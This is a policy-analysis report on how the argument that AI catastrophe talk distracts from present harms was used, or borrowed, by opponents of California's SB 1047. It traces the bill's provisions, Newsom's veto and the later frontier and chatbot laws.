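# Industry and accelerationist use of the "focus on real harms" argument in AI policy

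## What is the distraction argument, and what counts as borrowing it?

The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on possible AI catastrophe diverts attention, money or legislation from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and lending decisions, non-consensual deepfakes, fraud, and injury to children by chatbots. Researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies how automated systems treat people and who should answer for it, made the argument prominent in the spring of 2023 as a reason to regulate AI companies more strictly. Executives and investors soon picked it up. Some of them, and later some lobbyists, used it against laws on the most powerful AI models while opposing or ignoring laws on present harms. Judging this second use requires knowing what the researchers asked for, which was much more than an end to talk of catastrophe.

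### The 2023 statements

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter had more than 1,800 signatures by that Friday and cited 12 pieces of research, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

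The paper's four listed authors objected within days. They were Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 in a dispute over the paper; the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major; and Margaret Mitchell, who had run ethical AI research at Google. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published their reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of those harms: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

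Gebru and colleagues warned in their statement that it is dangerous to be distracted by fantasies of AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse, so their warning applies to people who promise abundance as much as to those who predict extinction.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also calls for regulation that would make clear when people are looking at synthetic media and would require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. It calls for builders to be accountable for their products' outputs, and for the people most exposed to these systems to have a say, including migrants at "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. The summary at the top reduces these demands to transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

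Other researchers reacted similarly. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reports that Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought the letter dwelt on speculative threats and proposed nothing to address the misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work and security failures of existing AI. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

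Meredith Whittaker brought the argument to a wider audience. She was president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind an encrypted messaging app, and had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a Pentagon contract. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, resigned from Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that such talk was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", particularly from the handful of corporations that control the technology. She found it stunning that Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. She argued that harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers can be existential for them, even if they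 are not existential for a millionaire investor in AI start-ups.

At the end of that month hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, carried by Malay Mail (2023), Whittaker said these predictions overshadowed harms that researchers had been documenting for years. She proposed privacy laws that limit the data companies may collect, and labour organising of the kind Hollywood's writers and actors were then attempting. She thought the privacy laws would also deprive companies of the data they need to build ever more powerful models. Her remedies for present harms would therefore have constrained the same firms that the pause letter's signatories wanted to slow down.

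By that summer the argument was widespread. Nature made it in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender made it in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine later printed under the blunter title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Bender was still making it in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies' alarms draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

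### The steps of the argument

Most versions come down to four steps:

1. AI catastrophe is speculative.
2. Present harms are documented.
3. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, so concern with catastrophe crowds out concern with present harms.
4. Therefore policy should turn to present harms.

Whittaker stated the first step as strongly as anyone when she said there was no more evidence of existential danger in 2023 than in 1950. She was quoted in an MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven, which Low (2023) reposted in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Her claim is about 2023, so anyone who repeats it later has to show that it still holds. It also depends on a second assumption, that policy may set speculative risks aside. Price and Connelly (2023) reject this assumption in *Nature and the Machines*, their reply to the Nature editorial.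 They cite a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under that rule, calling a catastrophe speculative doesn't justify ignoring it until someone says how improbable it is.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

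The third step makes this an argument about *distraction*, and it is the most contested. Heaven's article in Low states that budgets and attention spans are limited, so harms less extreme than nuclear war may get overlooked. Some people who use the argument add that this is deliberate. In the same article, Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people in the industry to take a position, because it is convenient to promise to control a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

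In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to spell out this step. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. They find the case largely unsupported. The launch of ChatGPT, for instance, explains the surge of investment better than talk of extinction does. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may help against discrimination but do nothing against extinction. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, so the verdict does not come from a neutral source, but readers can check the reasoning.

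Price and Connelly are ruder about the third step and compare it to the belief that one must stop walking to chew gum. That comparison doesn't apply to milder versions of the argument. In *AI Risks*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders largely side with the ethics researchers and warn against letting apocalyptic forecasts "strategically distract" from immediate concerns, but they also think society is big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, takes a similar position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, the sole focus. This form of the argument is about how much attention each risk should get, so a person can accept it and still support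 laws against catastrophe.

A speaker who takes the fourth step, and says that laws against catastrophe draw attention away from real victims, takes on a commitment to laws that address present harms, or at least owes an account of what else would address them. The complaint is that lawmakers are giving their limited attention to the wrong harms, which makes sense only if they ought to give it to the present ones. Someone who stops at the first step, and says only that catastrophe is science fiction, has given a reason to oppose laws against catastrophe but has made no such commitment.

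The investor Marc Andreessen illustrates the difference. He is an accelerationist, someone who thinks AI development should go faster and that most attempts to restrain it do harm. On 6 June 2023, the day after Whittaker gave a keynote in Berlin, he published a long essay on how AI would save the world. In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, Meyer (2023) noted that the two overlapped. Both dismissed existential risk as unscientific, and Andreessen, like many critics of Big Tech, suspected that regulation would protect a cartel of large firms. He and Whittaker shared this starting point but agreed on very little after it, since he concluded that everyone should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

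### Two kinds of law

Frontier rules are laws that regulate developers of the most powerful AI models and are aimed mainly at catastrophic risks. The standard example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Harm-focused rules are laws that regulate particular uses of AI and are aimed at present harms. One example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covers algorithmic discrimination in decisions about such things as jobs, housing and credit. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes or contributes to unlawful worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group.

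A legislature can take up both kinds in one session. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several deepfake bills in the same period as the veto.

The division is less clear than the labels suggest. Gebru and colleagues asked for disclosure of training data and model architectures to address present harms, but the duty would fall on the developer however a customer later used the model, so it falls on both sides of the division. Opponents of frontier rules often say that law should govern uses, not models. The 2023 statement does not support them on this point, since it put the burden on the companies that build generative systems as well as on those that deploy them.

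### A test of conduct

In this report, a speaker borrows the distraction argument if they use it to oppose frontier rules, but ignore or oppose harm-focused rules when those are under consideration.

| Made the argument? | Opposed a frontier rule? | Harm-focused rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Supported | Consistent use |
| Yes | Yes | Ignored | Borrowing, by silence |
| Yes | Yes | Opposed | Borrowing, against the argument's own conclusion |
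| Yes | No | Ignored or opposed | Inconsistent, but no borrowing |
| No | Yes | Any | Ordinary opposition |

Whittaker and the March statement belong in the first row. The March statement attacked the pause letter and asked for disclosure rules and liability for builders. Whittaker criticised the later extinction warnings and asked for privacy law. A consistent user may fight a frontier rule as hard as any lobbyist does, but also asks for rules on present harms.

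An interview alone is seldom enough to classify anyone. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time …’*, reported that in June 2023 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, dismissed debates about extinction as a distraction from real issues with the technology. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, but answering the other two requires evidence about bills.

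"On the table" means an actual proposal before a legislature or agency where the speaker was active or could easily have been. Silence on a bill in a distant state is weak evidence, and silence from a professor with no policy staff is weaker evidence than silence from a company that employs lobbyists in the capital where the vote took place. A single letter opposing a bill is also weak evidence, because a trade group may fight one discrimination bill over its drafting and support the next. A series of such letters is much stronger evidence. The hardest speakers to place are those who say that existing law already covers present harms. They have at least said what should protect the victims, and whether their answer is a good one depends on whether anybody enforces that law and whether the speaker wants it enforced.

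The test leaves out motive because motives, unlike bills, letters, testimony and lobbying filings, are mostly not public. People on all sides made accusations about motive in 2023. Critics of the pause letter suspected that Elon Musk, who signed it and whose foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, wanted to slow down a competitor. Tegmark told Reuters that this idea was "quite hilarious". Whittaker suspected that Hinton feared for the standing of men like himself. Neither suspicion was easy to check. Likewise, a lobbyist who sincerely believes that every AI law does more harm than good can leave the same records as one who will say whatever the client pays for, so the test puts them in the same row.

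## What did opponents of California's SB 1047 say about real harms?

Some opponents of SB 1047 complained that it ignored real harms, but most of the opposition rested on other grounds, a few of them good. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and by September its opponents had given their reasons in letters, op-eds and interviews. During those months the legislature was also considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on present harms, so anyone who wanted laws on deepfakes or biased decision tools had a bill to support. The campaign therefore left many of the records needed to compare what opponents said about real harms with what they did.

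### What the bill required

The legislature passed the final version on 28 and 29 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave developers duties only for a "covered model", one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A firm that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, took on the duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency was to update the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

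The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included harm on that scale from a model that did something with little human supervision that would be a crime if a person did it. Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, covering how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, and publish a redacted version.

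The bill required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and barred them from releasing one that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a late amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic stopped the Attorney General from suing over careless safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told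 the authorities about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

None of these duties dealt with biased decisions, deepfakes or everyday fraud, so opponents who made that observation were right about the text.

### Was the risk fictional?

On 19 June, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, one of its partners. Midha (2024) called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction and theoretical". He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, or turn into Skynet, the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films. Two months later, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business groups and think tanks told the governor that the harms were "entirely theoretical",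 since nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat.

Wiener had already answered this in an 11 August letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the bill's focus was not *Terminator* scenarios but threats such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. The research that the coalition cited doesn't address these cases, because a terrorist with a capable model doesn't need it to learn anything on its own. Wiener did slightly overstate the bill's distance from *Terminator* scenarios, since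 its category of crimes committed with little human supervision covers a model acting by itself.

The lack of any catastrophe so far was also weak evidence about the models that the bill would cover. In an earlier letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) noted that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. The models that had caused no catastrophe were therefore smaller ones, which the bill did not cover. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the bill's critics in Congress, argues against waiting by citing youth activists who had watched social media do damage before anyone legislated and wanted rules on AI to come first this time.

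Midha's firm also made an argument that does not depend on the risk being fictional. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August (a16z, 2024) that the bill would add little because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons, or to launch large cyberattacks. A firm can argue both that a danger is imaginary and that existing law covers it, as lawyers often do. But criminal law punishes the attacker, usually after the attack, while SB 1047 would have required developers to check beforehand whether their models could help an attacker.

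### Did attention belong elsewhere?

Midha went further than calling the risk unlikely. He said legislators had focused too much on it, that safety concerns were "a complete distraction at the moment", and that government should turn to what he called AI security. By this he meant protection against spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim), deepfakes and misinformation, which AI lets bad actors produce faster and in greater volume. He wanted more investment in defensive AI, better tools for enforcement agencies, and regulation of "specific high-risk applications" and malicious users.

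He did not say which applications. Software that ranks job applicants or sets credit terms would be an obvious candidate, but every threat he described involves a criminal or a hostile state, and discrimination usually involves neither. At the end he told listeners they could read the bill, call their Assembly member to oppose it, and speak up online, but he did not suggest a bill for them to support.

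Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley and her party's senior member on the House science committee, made the argument more fully. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and the displacement of workers. She wrote that there was ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination but little of mass casualties. On mass casualties, she cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had criticised the 2023 pause letter.

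Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, criticized the bill more mildly. In a statement that Opportunity Now reprinted in *Silicon Valley Reps*, he said he had been pushing for regulation to protect workers and address misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality. He agreed that AI needed legislation, but thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses. On 15 August, he, Lofgren and six other House Democrats from California signed a letter to Newsom. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that they faulted the bill for dwelling on the most extreme harms imaginable and paying too little attention to deepfakes and disinformation.

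Business groups picked up Lofgren's argument within two days. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) quoted her list of neglected harms on its news site. The same day, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and repeated her claim that the bill overemphasised hypothetical risks while neglecting issues like misinformation. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024), sent to Newsom on 6 September, opens instead with complaints about safety guarantees, liability, shutdown mandates and the duty of cloud companies to identify their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also cited Lofgren and Khanna, but only for their worries about the bill's "vast scope".

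Wiener replied to Lofgren that the California legislature considers bills one at a time and does not expect any of them to solve everything. He listed nine others that he supported, including AB 2930, which would require developers and users of automated decision tools to carry out impact assessments; AB 1856, which would extend the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes; and several on deceptive election material. The nine bills cover discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, but not environmental impacts or lost jobs. SB 1047 could still have used up time and goodwill that the others needed, as the distraction argument asserts, but neither Lofgren nor Midha gave an example.

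Wiener added that several of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. He did not name them, so his remark is not evidence that any particular company did so.

### Should the law target uses?

Some opponents also objected that SB 1047 regulated the development of AI models rather than their use. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for accidents that drivers cause in cars they have modified. The R Street coalition said the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated "model development instead of misuse," and that laws could hold bad actors directly responsible for any misuse. Ramaswamy wrote that regulation of technology has typically begun when a product reaches consumers, and credited American success to this.

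People with less at stake in the venture capital business, or at least a different stake, held the same view. Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but SB 1047 was not one of them. He said he would welcome, for example, rules to stop non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told her that practical laws would deal with autonomous weapons, self-driving cars or scammers who clone a mother's voice.

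None of this depends on the distraction argument. A person could think that engineered pandemics are the worst risk AI poses and still want the law to target the people who engineer them. The principle also doesn't reliably protect people from present harms. Two of the bills on Wiener's list, AB 2930 and a bill requiring tools to detect AI-generated content, put duties on AI developers, and a strict rule against regulating developers would have weakened both.

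In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) replied with an example of a present harm. He described an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but a developer cannot take back a model that anyone has been able to download, and a rule against misuse leaves the police to pursue each user separately. The developer's decision to release the model was therefore the one that mattered.

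Wiener replied that developers already faced liability. Anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under ordinary tort law, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between developers and customers often block claims for purely economic loss. His objection applies to business losses, but most victims of a mass-casualty event would never have signed a contract with an AI company.

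### Open source and startups

By volume, most of the opposition was about matters such as liability, compliance costs and open source, rather than whether the harms were real or which harms deserved attention. Ramaswamy's 14-page letter has seven sections, which cover startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, shutdown and open source. It also makes a constitutional argument about interstate commerce, but it never argues that lawmakers should attend to discrimination or deepfakes instead. The U.S. Chamber called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal efforts, and worried about its effect on small businesses that build on open-source models. An earlier letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, is about liability, compliance costs, thresholds and open source.

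Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, combined these complaints with one about present harms. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm …*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, "shackle" open-source development and cripple academic research. She added that, "most alarmingly", it did nothing about bias and deepfakes. She gave that point one sentence and spent the rest of the paragraph on the threshold and its effect on universities.

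Several of the practical claims were wrong about the bill, or became wrong as lawmakers amended it.

| Opponent | Claim | Reply | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midha | Developers must prove that nobody could use their models for anything hazardous | Brookings: the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty | Reasonable care |
| Y Combinator, a start-up incubator | Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Wiener: perjury requires a deliberate lie | No perjury clause, only civil liability for false statements |
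| Li and Lofgren | A "kill switch" would devastate open source | Wiener and Bengio: developers need to shut down only what they control | Only models and copies under the developer's control |
| Li | "Budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models | Brookings: the duties fall only on developers above the cost thresholds | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning |

Opponents had a better case on the shutdown rule than Wiener allowed. Ramaswamy pointed out in early August that the rule applied to copies and modified versions only if the developer controlled them, but had no such limit for covered models themselves. Brookings agreed that this could have caused confusion, and the final amendments fixed it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener also presented the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community. CalChamber's objections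 were less excusable. In its veto request of 6 September, it still objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability", a week after the legislature had passed a text whose standard was reasonable care.

Midha and his interviewer also misread the bill's computing threshold, mistaking a total number of operations for a speed. The interviewer said that the bill's parameters would have caught a 1990s Apple Macintosh, and Midha called this a great example. According to a16z's own letter, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it would need about 200,000 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

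Opponents also made opposite predictions. Ramaswamy expected the thresholds to cover more and more startups as companies used more computing power. R Street had complained in an earlier letter that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. Both could happen. A covered model must also cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing can take a model of a given size out of the bill's scope, while bigger budgets bring new models in. Wiener's flat assurance that the bill did not apply to startups was true only of startups that spend less than $100 million on a single model, and Ramaswamy noted that several in a16z's portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training.

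A narrower form of the open-source objection also survives, and it doesn't depend on present harms. Brookings conceded that the bill would discourage developers from openly releasing a dangerous model if a jury might find the release careless. It thought a jury might, because people can strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Supporters of the bill would see this deterrent as a reason to want the rule, while people who think open models are worth the risk would see it as a real drawback.

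### Who relied on the distraction argument?

The letters from Ramaswamy, the U.S. Chamber and the R Street coalition opposed the bill on ordinary grounds. The coalition contrasted theoretical harms with real ones, but by real harm it meant damage to California's "innovation economy". It correctly noted that the legislature had advanced a number of bills against misuse, but it endorsed none of them. CalChamber and the L.A. Area Chamber repeated others' argument that theoretical harms distract from real ones. Whether they merely borrowed it depends on how they responded to bills on discrimination and deepfakes.

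Lofgren used the argument sincerely, and her record gave it some support. In a follow-up letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' site, California members of Congress said they had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. They credited it with leading to a federal framework for managing AI risks and said it focused heavily on how AI systems affect society. The law produced research and guidance, but it gave no enforceable rights to people turned down by a biased system. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level. Wiener had already reminded her that Congress had not passed even a privacy law. Her letter did not mention the state bills on the harms she listed, but this is weak evidence against her because she rarely wrote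 to the state legislature about anything. Her case is closer to consistent use of the argument than to borrowing. Khanna's statement suggests the same about him, but it is too short to be strong evidence.

Li is harder to classify. Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from a16z, and that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her op-ed mentioned it. Fortune should have told its readers, as it told them that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's reply. The investment does not make her objections wrong, and her later conduct does not suggest that she was trying to avoid regulation. After the veto, she helped to lead the group that Newsom convened to develop "workable guardrails". According to the California Senate, the group was to study frontier models and their risks. She offered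 to work with Wiener on better legislation on bias and deepfakes but named no bill. Ng did name a harm and the kind of rule he wanted for it. He objected to SB 1047's drafting and its target, and did not claim that the bill drew attention away from victims.

The remaining case is Midha, who fits the definition of borrowing by silence. He called concern with catastrophe a distraction and asked for rules on high-risk applications. At the time, the legislature he was asking people to lobby was considering bills on deepfakes and automated decisions. His firm, a16z, had more than $35 billion in committed capital and could have found out about them. But one interview is weak evidence about a whole firm, and a16z's position on later bills that regulate particular uses would be better evidence.

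## Did Governor Newsom's veto lead to rules on actual risks?

Newsom signed many laws on present harms, but his veto of SB 1047 did not lead to them. He had already signed most of the 2024 laws when he vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a frontier AI law that was lighter than SB 1047 and vetoed two of the strictest bills on present harms that reached him. He did not accept stricter rules on chatbots and employers until 2026, and that autumn his administration also recommended frontier rules tougher than SB 1047.

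### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose what to regulate. He thought its cost and computing thresholds could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

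These objections support different rules. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state needs frontier rules that cover more developers, but if the danger lies in where companies deploy AI, it needs rules for hospitals, banks and employers and can leave most developers alone. The complaint about basic functions is also hard to apply to the bill, which regulated how developers trained, tested and released a model, not each task a customer gave it. Where a model is deployed is also a poor guide to the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a high-risk environment, and the chatbot makes no critical decision.

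Some of the wording in Newsom's veto message resembles the distraction argument. He wrote of "threats that could emerge" from AI when discussing SB 1047, but of "specific, known risks" when discussing the bills he had signed, and he ended by asking for protection against "actual threats". He listed current risks that the legislature had addressed, including deepfakes, misinformation, lost privacy and disruption at work. The list also included threats to critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 covered too.

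Newsom rejected the argument's premise that catastrophe is too speculative to legislate about. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, provided it acted on empirical evidence. He never claimed that SB 1047 had taken time or attention away from other bills. The closest he came was saying that it had "magnified the conversation" about emerging threats, which he did not offer as a criticism. The distraction argument requires a claim about lost attention, so his veto message counts as ordinary opposition to the bill and not as a borrowed form of that argument.

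Press coverage made Newsom's veto message sound closer to the "real harms" argument than it was. Fortune (2024) reported that he had called for a future bill covering only AI that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data in high-risk environments. Newsom did criticise SB 1047 for ignoring those factors, but he promised further work on safety protocols, guardrails and "severe consequences for bad actors", not a bill limited to those uses.

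Other readers doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI policy in the newsletter thezvi, did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. He thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were more likely explanations. He may be right, but nobody can check Newsom's motives directly. It is easier to check whether Newsom later treated bills as his veto message implied he would.

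### The bills he had already signed

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) states that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, but it lists 18, the number also given in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom had signed 14 of the 18 before the day of the veto, so the veto cannot have made those 14 possible. The same legislature passed all 18 along with SB 1047, so a prominent bill on catastrophic risk did not stop lawmakers from acting on present harms, though it may still have hindered the other bills.

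Nine of the 18 bills deal with deepfakes and digital replicas. They extend child pornography law to AI-generated images, make it a crime to distribute sexually explicit fakes that cause serious distress, and require social media platforms to give victims a way to report such images. They also protect performers' voices and likenesses, and require large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material that users report.

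Two more laws put duties directly on AI developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires them to mark what their systems generate and offer tools for identifying it. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for both kinds of disclosure in their 2023 statement. These duties apply whatever a customer later does with the system, so Newsom evidently disagreed with a16z and the R Street coalition that the law should target misuse and leave developers alone.

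Several of the remaining bills require little of the industry. One defines AI, one adds AI literacy to the school curriculum framework, and one sets up a working group on AI in education. SB 1120 requires AI used by health insurers to judge a treatment request on the patient's own medical history, and prohibits it from replacing a health care provider's decision. It is the only one of the 18 bills that governs how an automated system may decide what an individual gets.

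None of the 18 laws deals with bias in hiring, housing or lending. Newsom had no chance to sign such a law in 2024 because AB 2930, the bill on automated decisions that Wiener had supported, died in the legislature. The lack of such a law is therefore not evidence of his preferences.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which orders the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. He directed the office to study water systems next, and then communications. These measures responded to catastrophic risk, but they assigned the work to a state agency and placed no safety duties on AI developers.

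### The working group and SB 53

Newsom also announced that day that three experts would help develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked them for an empirical analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. If he had thought that worrying about catastrophe distracted from present harms, he might have asked them about hiring software or chatbots for children instead.

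The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate models and collect reports of incidents. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these recommendations as balancing innovation with the need for transparency, safety and trust, and credits them as the basis for SB 53, the frontier AI law that Newsom signed in September 2025.

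Wiener also wrote SB 53. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, explains that the bill requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state. An incident counts as catastrophic if at least 50 people die, it involves a chemical or biological weapon, or losses from theft or damage exceed $1 billion. SB 53 has none of SB 1047's outside audits or shutdown requirements. The article calls it a compromise that requires transparency but gives the state little control.

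SB 53 does not meet the objections in Governor Newsom's veto message. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore does not cover a small, specialised model that is just as dangerous as a large one. Its duties also do not depend on whether a model is deployed in a hospital or a bank. The bill Newsom signed differed from the one he vetoed mostly in how much it required of developers, which suggests he cared more about the burden of those duties than about the size threshold.

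### The vetoes of October 2025

Two weeks later, on 13 October, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Both bills concerned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and both addressed harm that AI was already causing children.

SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and people harmed by violations can sue (DLA Piper, 2025). *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as part of a package that safeguards children while encouraging innovation. Tech Policy Press reported that Newsom's office had weighed in on SB 243 while legislators were working on it, so the text may partly reflect what he was willing to accept.

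AB 1064 would have gone further than SB 243 by barring companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. EPIC, a privacy group, describes the bill's limits as more substantial than those of SB 243. Newsday reported a penalty of $25,000 for each violation. Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, and he promised to build on SB 243 the following year.

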